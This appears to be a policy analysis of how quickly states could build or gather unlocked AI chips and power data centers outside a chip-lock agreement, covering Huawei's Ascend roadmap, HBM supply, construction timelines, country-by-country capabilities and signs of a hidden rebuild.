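Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192. Each chip in the SuperPoD has about half the computing power of an H100, so a full SuperPoD would have about 4,100 H100e, and 36 SuperPoDs would match the Grok 4 figure on paper.

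Comparing systems by their number of linked chips can be misleading. In Nvidia's system, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so the SuperPoD is built in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links that can get congested. The design should work well for jobs that software can divide so that most data moves between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well it handles other jobs.

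Good software therefore matters even more to Huawei than to Nvidia, but software is Huawei's weakest area. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. As of September 2026, leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia's chips and used Chinese ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Much of Huawei's output might therefore contribute little to a frontier training run at first, though it could free better chips for training.

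Huawei's software should improve as more people use it. In 2025, the company promised to publish the code of CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's programming software, by the end of that year. The 950 also adds hardware support for the style of programming that Nvidia's software uses. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies, which are short of compute and tend to share their work, could help Huawei find and fix problems quickly. But Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

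### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei planned to release the 950DT at the end of 2026, the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later (Fortune 2025). By June 2026 it expected to launch the 950DT in August (WinBuzzer, *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August*, 2026). That September it split the 960 into two versions and moved the first, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie 2026) describes the 960DT as the training version and notes that Huawei admitted it couldn't keep up with demand.

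The specifications published in 2025, which Tom's Hardware lists, give the 960 twice the speed of the 950. The 960 would then be about equal to Nvidia's H100, four to five years after the H100 first shipped. Huawei would have closed some of the gap with the H100 sooner than it planned.

However, an earlier launch may not produce more compute. The 960's specifications also include 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as a full 950DT. A given supply of HBM would therefore make half as many 960s, and since each would be twice as fast, total compute would be the same. The shortage was already affecting customers in September 2026, when The Straits Times reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight supplies of components. DeepSeek alone planned to use at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make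 in 2026.

Huawei says that its networking can make up for weaker chips and that its largest clusters can support a million of them. It also claims that a system built from the 960 will be able to train models with up to 10 trillion parameters (Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*). Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, is more optimistic than Epoch AI. He argues that whole systems matter more than single chips, and that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap.

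Epoch AI's own rough prices give Chan's argument some support. At $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A state that mainly wanted to run models might find Huawei's chips adequate. But better networking doesn't supply more HBM. Chan's argument is about how much use customers get from each chip, so it and Epoch AI's estimate of total output could both be right.

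Huawei hopes to make faster chips mainly by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is using the method first in phones and plans to use it in Ascend AI chips from 2030. By 2031, it aims to use two layers of 5 nm-class logic to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. Stacking will be much harder with large AI dies, because they run hot and every stack needs at least two working dies. Nvidia is likely to stack denser dies in 2028.

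### How fast China moved

The table counts years from September 2020, when TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei.

| Milestone | Date | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class SMIC processor in a Huawei phone | August 2023 | 3 |
| About 500,000 Ascends shipped in a year, with heavy use of TSMC dies | 2024 | 4 |
| Enough SMIC capacity for more than a million Ascends a year | End of 2025 | 5 |
| Mass production of the 950PR, probably with Chinese logic and memory | Early 2026 | 5½ |
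| Trial production of Chinese HBM3E | August 2026 | 6 |
| Parity with Nvidia | Unlikely by 2030, according to Epoch AI | More than 9 |

Another state could take more or less time than China did. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022 and had little reason to settle for Huawei's Ascend chips before then, so a state with no alternative might have moved faster. But few states have a company like Huawei or a domestic market as large as China's, and a stricter embargo would have denied China the foreign dies, memory and machines it relied on.

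China now makes enough chips to meet a modest fixed target quickly. At its 2026 rate, Huawei makes 146,000 H100e in two months. Reaching that total would take about three and a half months counting only chips with Chinese memory, and a little over 14 months counting only those with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone should be enough to reach it in less than two months. These figures use the chips' rated performance, and with its current software Huawei would need considerably more chips to do the same training work.

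Catching up with Nvidia is going much more slowly. Huawei had a competitive AI chip in 2019, but its best chip in 2026 has half the rating of one that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030. China's chips are improving at roughly the same pace as the leading chips, so the delay is staying about constant. The difference in total compute is still growing. Huawei will make about 22 million H100e less than Nvidia in 2026, and if it used only Chinese HBM, it would make nearly 100 million less in 2028.

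## Power supply and data-center construction

AI chips need electricity, cooling and a building to run. A state can prepare all three while it gathers chips, so construction lengthens the rebuild only if it takes longer than getting the chips. To check whether it does, an analyst has to estimate how many megawatts (MW, millions of watts) the chips would need and how many months the state would take to build that much capacity.

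### From chips to megawatts

The first conversion is a multiplication:

site power = number of chips × watts per chip × cooling overhead

The power estimate for each chip should include its share of the power used by the server and the network. According to Berg and Ho, a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW, which agrees with the earlier figure from CoreWeave's disclosures. Each chip takes 700 watts, and the processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server take another 575 watts per chip. Storage, switches and other equipment outside the servers add about 10%.

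These figures cover only IT power, the electricity used by computing equipment. Berg and Ho add 10% for cooling and other overhead. Patel and Nishball expect a 100,000-chip cluster to use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 180 MW, which suggests an overhead closer to 20%. The 146,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example would need about 219 MW of IT power, or 240–265 MW including overhead.

The same compute takes more power on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's. Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that a CloudMatrix 384, built from Ascend 910Cs, draws about 559 kilowatts including its network and storage, and performs 300 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. That performance equals about 303 H100s, so each H100-equivalent (H100e) takes roughly 1,840 watts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a working Huawei data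 center in Inner Mongolia, which partly uses older 910Bs, needs 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100e, or 2,100 watts each.

The table compares these figures with those for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW and 127,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the site's first building.

| Chips | IT power for 100,000 H100e | IT power for the Grok 4 run (146,000 H100e) |
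|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200s at Abilene | 81 MW | 118 MW |
| H100s, servers only | 130 MW | 186 MW |
| H100s with network and storage | 150 MW | 219 MW |
| Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 | 184 MW | 269 MW |
| Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs at Horinger | 210 MW | 306 MW |
| Ascend 950DTs planned for Horinger | About 360 MW | About 530 MW |

The last row is the least certain because it comes from Epoch AI's projection for a building due in 2028. The 950DT does badly because each chip would draw about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the equipment, but has only half an H100's rating.

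If power is the limit, a state using weak chips gets less compute from the same supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400 MW site full of CloudMatrix systems would have just over half the training compute of an American site of the same size. With Nvidia H200s, it would have about 90% of the American site's compute.

### The steps of a build

A builder first needs a site and permission to use it. The site then needs power, from the grid or from generators nearby. Transformers lower the high-voltage supply to a level the equipment can use, and switchgear routes the power and cuts off faulty circuits. Crews can put up the building and install the cooling during the electrical work. Technicians then install the servers and wire them together. Finally, engineers commission the site by running power, cooling and network together under load and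 fixing whatever fails.

Power usually limits how quickly a data center can be brought online in the United States. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that the shell takes 18–24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years, a figure from the property company JLL.

Installing the computers is much quicker. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, reports that training at Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, began 19 days after the first rack arrived. New clusters also break down often. Patel and Nishball calculate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. Engineers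 therefore need spare servers and software that lets a training run continue after faults.

Builders can avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and finished 360 MW of on-site generation in January 2026, according to Cleanview. A buyer who orders now might wait far longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s and that a new transmission line takes about a decade. Transformers are also in short supply. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a warning from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of significant deficits.

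Turbines are also poorly suited to powering AI training, because thousands of chips start and pause together, making the load swing sharply. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) examined a site with eight turbines that could nominally meet its peak demand, and concluded that the swings could damage the turbines unless software or the chips smooth the load, or other energy sources share it.

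A state that used solar power with batteries would need fewer gas turbines. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes sites with no grid connection that get 90% of their electricity from solar panels and 10% from gas. A typical American solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, but that includes grid-connection studies, which an isolated site could skip. The state would need a lot of sunny land, and enough panels and batteries to supply 500 MW around the clock for about 360,000 H100e.

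### How long recent sites took

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table uses Epoch AI's records for Abilene and Horinger, and its *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*. It shows IT power, and times in months from the first visible work.

| Site | What the builder started with | First large block | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | A former Electrolux factory and portable gas generators | 139 MW after 4 months | 278 MW after 10 months |
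| Colossus 2, Memphis | An existing building, with gas turbines across the state line | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Stargate, Abilene | Uncleared land with a 200 MW substation built in 2022 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months (estimated) |
| Huawei, Horinger | Uncleared land | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months |

Colossus 1 was built in record time, in large part because xAI started with an existing building. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. xAI also brought in generators, so it could run 100,000 H100s well before the site had its full grid supply. Workers were still connecting a second substation six months later.

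Power can be the last thing to arrive, even when the building is ready. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months. Epoch AI's image from about that time shows enough cooling for 200 MW, but workers hadn't fully connected the turbines, so Epoch AI dates first operation six weeks later.

Horinger's slow growth is harder to explain. One of its buildings was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't judge it operational until May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, but the images can't confirm or rule this out. They show only finished cooling equipment and signs of activity, not how many servers are inside.

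Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing for sites that reach a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW). GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. These projects are all unusually large. A state would also need time to choose a site, design the buildings and order equipment, which these figures exclude.

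The records also show how fast a site grows once its first block is running. Colossus 2 added about 90 MW a month, Abilene 55 and Horinger 9. A rough time for any larger target is then

months needed = months to first block + (power needed − first block) / MW added per month

For the Grok 4 run on H100s, this gives about 8 months at Colossus 2's pace and 18 at Abilene's. With the Ascend chips used at Horinger, it gives 20 months at Abilene's pace and four years at Horinger's. A state in a hurry would build several campuses at once rather than rely on one slow campus. With enough crews and equipment, it could build five and train across them or divide the work among them.

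### What a government can order

Permits, land acquisition and local opposition can delay data-center construction. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where a Stargate site is being built, has banned future data centers, and that residents oppose another site in Michigan. Epoch AI also thinks xAI may have put Colossus 2's turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. A state that treated the rebuild as a national emergency could probably remove most of these delays by waiving permits, taking land and overriding local opposition.

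A state can also give its own project priority for power and equipment. Berg and Ho cite the US Defense Production Act, which the government invoked more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the top priority rating that the Manhattan Project used for its supplies. They suggest taking power from nearby plants. Raising the Abilene project's planned 3.4 GW to 7.4 GW would take less than 3% of Texas's generating capacity. The electricity still has to reach the site, so a state that didn't want to build long transmission lines would do better to put the data center beside an existing power plant.

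Berg and Ho estimate that the American national project, with its 27 million H100e, would need 7.4 GW, which looks low. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, it would need 23 GW. More efficient chips account for some of the difference, but the calculation also assumes 40% utilization and seems to reduce the power in proportion. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data still draws a lot of electricity, so a planner should provide for nearly full power.

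A government can't quickly expand the factories that make turbines and transformers. If it has a domestic manufacturer, it can take units meant for other customers, who then have to wait longer. It can't take units from a foreign manufacturer, and the other keyholders might block a sale. Berg and Ho cite an earlier finding that power plants above 3 GW take around five years to build, though they expect government backing to shorten this considerably.

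The state can avoid some of the problem by using buildings that already have power, including any site it seizes along with locked chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Thirty sites of that size would hold enough chips for the Grok 4 run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of data-center power use. A government could clear ordinary servers out of some of these buildings, though this would disrupt whoever was using them. Training across thirty sites would be less efficient, and engineers would have to upgrade the cooling in some of them, but the state would not need a new power plant. Small sites would also be harder to notice for anyone watching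 for large power users.

### Spare power in China, the United States and Europe

China has little trouble finding electricity for AI. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue that chips, not power, limit China. They report that it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole American grid has. That grid has more than 1,000 GW, so China has added upwards of 70 GW a year on average. Most of the new capacity serves other growing demand, but all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need only about 2 to 3 GW at the Horinger ratios, or less than 5% of one year's addition.

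DeepSeek also seems to be planning for far more power than its first chips can use. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants its Inner Mongolia data center, planned for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, to reach gigawatt scale eventually, but that the schedule for installing the chips depends on how many Huawei can make. Those chips would need a bit under 300 MW, based on Epoch AI's projection for the same model at Horinger.

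According to CNAS, power was the most common limit on AI companies in the United States in 2024 and 2025, and chip production replaced it in 2026. Power hadn't become easy to get, but companies had found ways around the grid and then run short of chips. CNAS also notes that companies order fewer chips when they expect to lack power. A locked-out state could make the reverse mistake and put off construction until its chips arrived.

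European countries have much smaller power systems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW would be about half of France's power generation, 90% of the United Kingdom's, and a quarter of Japan's. The Grok 4 run would take less than 1% of British generation, so a medium-sized country could supply it if the wires and transformers were in the right place. Matching Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e with H100s would take about 5% of British generation, not counting cooling. That is possible in an emergency, but it would noticeably affect other users. Local grids can run short much sooner than national ones. In 2023, for example, Microsoft got permission to run its Dublin data center on gas.

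### When power sets the rebuild time

At any date, the state can run only as much compute as both its chips and its power allow:

running compute = the lower of (chips in hand, available power / power per chip)

Suppose a state gets 20,000 H100s a month and starts building a data center on the day the first ones arrive. Its chips need another 30 MW every month. If it builds at Abilene's pace, it has no power for 16 months, by which time it has 320,000 chips that need 480 MW. The first building provides 103 MW. The site's power capacity then grows faster than the chips' demand, but it doesn't catch up until about month 31, when chip supply replaces power as the limit.

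If the same state starts with an existing building and matches Colossus 2's pace, it has 239 MW after 8 months, enough to power every chip it has by then. After that, chip supply is the limit. The difference between these cases comes almost entirely from the starting point and the availability of turbines, so an estimate should list the buildings, substations and generators a state could take over before assuming any construction time.

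Power is most likely to delay a state that gets its chips quickly. At the 2025 rate, smugglers could deliver enough chips for the Grok 4 training run in four months, and hardly anyone can build a data center that fast. A state with its own fab would wait 6 to 20 months for its first unlocked chips. A fast builder needs about as long to finish a data center, so either the chips or the data center could be ready last. Chips the state already holds have power at their current sites, and need a new site only if the state wants them all in one place.

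A state that has to build a chip industry first can usually leave power out of its estimate. Building the industry takes five years or more, which is enough time to get power even at the average American wait of four years, provided the state orders its transformers and turbines early. The exception is a state trying to match a target that keeps growing. The record for power at a single AI site doubles every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for compute grows faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. A state whose chips never became more efficient would have to multiply its power by 3.3 each year to keep up with the compute record, while its rivals multiplied theirs by 2.3.

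## Which states could do it

Electricity would stop very few states from running a modest unlocked cluster, but a lack of chips would stop most of them. Four questions give a quick idea of whether a particular state could rebuild:

1. Does it have authority over an AI chip designer and a leading-edge fab?
2. Does it hold a large stock of unlocked chips?
3. Can it power a large cluster?
4. Can suppliers abroad stop it?

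A state can have authority over a company because the company is based there or because its factory is there, and the two places often differ. The American government could order Nvidia to design a chip without a lock, but it couldn't order TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to make it.

A state could make unlocked chips if it controls a chip designer and a fab, and if foreign suppliers can't stop it before it has made enough. It could gather existing unlocked chips if it has a large stock of them and can power them. Foreign suppliers matter much less to a state that gathers chips, because they can't take back chips that have already arrived.

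The answers depend on the target. For the Grok 4 run, a large stock means 146,000 H100e, and a large cluster needs about 250 MW. Every state considered here could probably find that much power in an emergency, so the table omits power. A fab counts as leading-edge if it can make 7 nm-class chips or better, which is a generous standard.

| State | Designer and leading-edge fab | Large unlocked stock | What it needs from abroad | Result |
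|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Both | Yes, about 2 million H100e | Chipmaking machines, some memory | Could make and gather chips |
| South Korea | Both, though its AI chip designers are small | Possibly | Machines, design software | Could make chips |
| Taiwan | The leading fabs, with masks for foreign designs | Possibly | HBM, machines, design software | Could make chips while its HBM lasted |
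| United States | The leading designers and some fabs | Yes, about 16 million H100e | Most packaging and HBM | Could gather chips, but make them only in part |
| United Arab Emirates | Neither | Yes, if planned sites fill up | Every stage | Could gather chips by seizing them |
| EU states other than the Netherlands | One American-owned fab, in Ireland | Yes together, but few could alone | Designs, HBM, packaging | Could gather chips jointly |
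| Japan | No fab until Rapidus starts production | Possibly | EUV machines, design software | Might gather chips now and make them later |
| United Kingdom | Designers only | Possibly | Every stage after design | Might gather chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Neither | Not from its first planned delivery | Every stage | Could do neither yet |
| Netherlands | Neither | Unlikely | Almost everything except lithography | Could do neither |
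| India | Many design engineers, no leading-edge fab | Unlikely | Every stage after design | Could do neither |
| Russia | No leading-edge fab | Unlikely | Every stage | Could do neither |

The entries "possibly" and "unlikely" are inferences, because public totals rarely list these countries separately. In MUFG's chart, all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together have 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. At most seven of them could therefore have had the 146,000 H100e needed to pass. The EU's total likewise limits how many of its member states could have passed.

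The longer new chips stay unlocked, the more states will be able to gather enough chips for the Grok 4 run, because that run needs a shrinking share of the world's compute. Which states could make chips changes much more slowly, because a newcomer needs years to build a fab.

### China, South Korea and Taiwan

China has a chip designer, a fab, a large stock and plenty of power. Its main weaknesses are HBM and imported machines. It also has some practice at pooling compute. CSIS describes a national network, launched in 2022, that was meant to connect computing centers like a power grid, with 60% of its capacity in a few hub areas. But a network of many sites is less useful for one training run than a single cluster, and the largest Chinese site with a public estimate is Huawei's Horinger data center, which Epoch AI put at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

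South Korea may have the most complete set of factories of any country. Samsung makes leading-edge logic and HBM and packages finished chips, and SK Hynix also makes HBM. Rebellions, a South Korean startup, has designed an AI chip that Samsung can make with its own memory. But Samsung is far behind TSMC in the scale of its contract chipmaking, and few developers have experience with Korean AI chips, so South Korea would probably need considerably more H100e than the formula gives.

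Taiwan has no AI chip designer comparable to Nvidia, but it might not need one. TSMC makes the masks for the chips it produces, so the government could order another run of the last unlocked Nvidia design without Nvidia's help, if the old production line still existed. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron makes memory in Taiwan, but most of the world's HBM comes from South Korea.

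Being able to rebuild doesn't make a state likely to try. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and on foreign customers for most of TSMC's income, and South Korea has an alliance with the United States to protect. Both have a lot to lose from breaking with the other keyholders.

### Why the Netherlands can't make AI chips

The Dutch government has great influence over who can build a leading-edge fab, through ASML, but it couldn't make an AI chip itself. Even if it seized every lithography machine on ASML's factory floor, it would have no leading-edge fab to put them in. A fab also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer, mostly from American and Japanese companies, and engineers who have spent years tuning all of them to work together. The chips also need a design, memory and packaging. Even ASML can't build its machines alone, since their mirrors come from Zeiss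 in Germany and their light sources from California.

The other stages of the supply chain are just as concentrated, but in different places. Koopmanschap and Barten note, for example, that nobody matches TSMC's scale or yield in packaging the leading AI chips. A government with authority over one of these stages can obstruct other states' production, but it can make chips itself only if it also has the remaining stages, or a partner that does.

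A refusal to sell lithography machines also works slowly, because existing fabs keep the machines they have, although they depend on ASML for parts and service. The Dutch government could therefore do more to stop a state from building a new fab than to stop a state with an existing fab from making a few hundred thousand chips.

### The United States

The United States wouldn't need to make any chips to reach a modest fixed target. It has 16 million H100e, about 110 times the number needed for the Grok 4 run, and most of them belong to a few companies under its authority.

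Replacing or adding to that stock without foreign help would be much harder, because the dies from TSMC's Arizona fab still went to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026. CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026) relays a New York Times report that advanced packaging has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before. Memory is a similar problem, because two of the three leading HBM makers are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American but has made most of its HBM in Asia.

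Intel could partly replace TSMC, since it has leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in the United States. But an American designer would have to adapt its chip to Intel's process, which is closer to designing a new chip than to removing a lock from an old one. Designing a new chip usually takes about two years. Even with Intel's help, the state would still be short of HBM.

The gaps should shrink as TSMC expands in Arizona. It plans six logic fabs and two packaging plants there, and in July 2026 it announced plans for several more of both. The third fab should start receiving equipment in September 2027, according to Chen. President Trump said in July 2026 that the expansion would give the United States half of the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had 16 logic and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could never match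 that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

That argument is about market share. Market share matters little for a modest rebuild, because the Arizona campus should eventually be able to make enough wafers for the Grok 4 run in about a month. One working packaging plant and one domestic source of HBM would do more for American independence than several extra logic fabs.

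Losing foreign suppliers could matter very quickly if the target is set relative to rivals. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year but every new chip went to other countries, their combined stock would pass America's 16 million H100e in about five months. This is an extreme case, because Taiwan and South Korea couldn't keep producing at that rate for long without American chip designs, software and machines. Each side could badly damage the other, so a complete break seems less likely than a partial one.

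### What an American national project could gather

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could gather about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would consolidate most private AI compute and that the project would have ample money and political support.

They began with Nvidia's data-center revenue, multiplied it by the American share of the world's AI compute, and wrote off the hardware over four years. This gave about $99 billion worth of chips in the United States at the time. They then extended the revenue trend, assuming that the American share stayed constant and that hardware made up 80% of the total cost. This gave about $230 billion a year, close to what the United States would spend today on a project that took the same share of its economy as the Apollo program did at its peak.

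The figure now looks low. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 alone. If 72% of that goes to the United States, the country will have more than 32 million by the end of 2026, a year before the project's date. Berg and Ho also left out Google's own chips, which provided about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

Some of those chips won't be running, though. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that companies had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 but were operating only about 16 million, because installation takes time.

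The more important assumption for a rebuild is that foreign factories keep shipping chips. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could cut Nvidia's supply. A dispute between keyholders might cut it even without a war. The estimate also predates any widespread locks, so it gives the amount of unlocked compute only if locks arrive after 2027.

### States that could mostly gather

The Gulf states have money and electricity but make no AI chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes their plans as of October 2025. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a campus that the Emirati company G42 is funding, would hold around 100,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each GB300 is given the B200's rating, that is about 250,000 H100e, more than the Grok 4 run needs. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN would begin with 18,000 GB300s, or about 45,000 H100e, and add hundreds of thousands of chips over five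 years.

Owning the building would not give these governments full control of the chips. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, but American companies would operate 400,000 of them. Chavez expects the export licenses to ban Chinese technology and staff and to give the United States inspection rights. HUMAIN would run its own machines, so it would have more experience working without American operators.

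An Emirati government could still seize everything on its soil, but it would then lose the operators, the spare parts and probably most software support. The chips might also be locked. American lawmakers have focused on exported chips, so those could get locks before chips sold in the United States.

Japan and Britain might each have enough unlocked chips for the Grok 4 run, but neither could replace them soon. Japan already makes many of the materials and machines that fabs need, and its position will improve if Rapidus succeeds. Britain has good chip designers but no leading-edge fab. India has fewer unlocked chips but is otherwise in a similar position to Britain, since the first large fab under construction there is for 28 nm and older processes. Russia is worse off than all three because its fabs are decades behind and sanctions have forced it since 2022 to get even ordinary foreign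 chips through intermediaries.

### Pooling resources

Two states that can't make AI chips separately may be able to make them together:

joint output = the lowest, across all stages, of the partners' combined capacity

Suppose one state can make logic dies for 300,000 AI chips a year but no HBM, and another can make HBM for 200,000 chips but no logic dies. Neither could make AI chips alone, but together they could make 200,000 a year if one of them had enough packaging capacity. Taiwan and South Korea are the obvious real example. Together they have nearly all the world's advanced packaging capacity and make most of its HBM, but they would still depend on American design software and Dutch lithography machines.

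States gain much less from partners that lack the same things. The EU's members could combine their chips into a stock of nearly 1.1 million H100e, about seven times what the Grok 4 run needs. Most of them have the same gaps in their chip industries, though. Pooling those industries would give them ASML's machines and the fab in Ireland, but no HBM and no major AI chip designer.

A coalition also brings back some of the dependence its members wanted to escape. The partner that makes the memory can stop supplying it, and any partner can reveal the plan or return to the old agreement. The members would have to decide who controls the finished chips, which is the problem a multi-keyholder lock is meant to solve.

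### A patron that supplies chips

A state that cannot make its own chips could get unlocked ones from a patron outside the agreement. China is currently the most likely patron. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is leading a campaign, backed by Beijing, to export Chinese AI technology.

Sales have been slow to follow. In August 2026 Huawei offered to build AI data centers for Egypt's government within 12 months, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The offer included 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 chips for running models, either 950-series or the older 910B. The deal would have been the first confirmed export of Ascends, after more than a year of attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

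The Egyptian order would provide only 900 to 1,000 H100e, so a client would need about 150 orders of that size for the Grok 4 run. Malaysia is considering a larger purchase. In September it was leaning toward Huawei chips for a $494 million state project, despite American opposition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C but had announced no decision. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, an assumed price based on Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT, it could buy about 25,000. These would provide 19,000 H100e, or 13% of what the Grok 4 run needs. The real number would be lower, because the budget presumably also has to cover buildings and servers.

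Huawei is also considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, its regional cloud chief told the South China Morning Post (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). But it can't meet demand at home. Supplying 146,000 H100e would take about 292,000 of its 950DT chips, more than nine-tenths of those that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. China would have to care enough about the client's success to leave its own companies short of chips. By 2028 China should have more to spare, and a client that needed only a few tens of thousands might get them sooner.

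The client state would also depend on China for spare parts, engineers and software updates for as long as it ran the chips. China could build its own lock into chips it sold abroad, which might leave a state that wanted to escape several keyholders with China as its only one.

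## Signs of a hidden rebuilding program

The other keyholders would want to discover a rebuild while they could still respond to it. They probably wouldn't see unlocked chips running, so they would have to look for indirect signs, such as a gap in a sales ledger, an unusual order for transformers or a building with more cooling than it seems to need. Most such oddities have innocent explanations. The table lists the main signs, with timings roughly inferred from how long recent fabs and data centers took to build.

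| Sign | What it suggests | How long before the compute runs | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from sales or inventory records | A hidden stock of chips | A few months at most | Resale, breakage, unsold stock, poor records |
| Orders for lithography machines | New capacity for logic dies | 1–3 years | Ordinary expansion, stockpiling before export controls |
| Orders for HBM or packaging equipment | A plan to finish AI chips at home | 1–2 years | Growth in the ordinary memory and processor business |
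| Fab construction | A domestic chip industry | 3–5 years | Any commercial fab |
| Orders for transformers, turbines and chillers | A large new user of power | Several months to 3 years | Commercial data centers, factories, grid repairs |
| Heat and satellite images | A site under construction or in use | 4–20 months for a new site, less for a converted one | Bitcoin mines, ordinary data centers, heavy industry |
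| Recruitment | A team with particular skills | Months to years | New companies, military research, retirement |
| Reports from insiders | The purpose of the program | Any time after the decision | Rumor, exaggeration, deliberate falsehood |

### Counting chips and finding buildings

An observer can try to account for every chip or search for the buildings that hold them. Public sources are much more useful for the first method. Epoch AI could name the owners of 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, but the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest to their owners, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster would then be no bigger than that, which is still about seven times what the Grok 4 run needs.

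National totals are too imprecise to reveal a hidden rebuilding program. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the compute available to China runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, a range six times the size of a hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e. An observer therefore needs records of individual chips.

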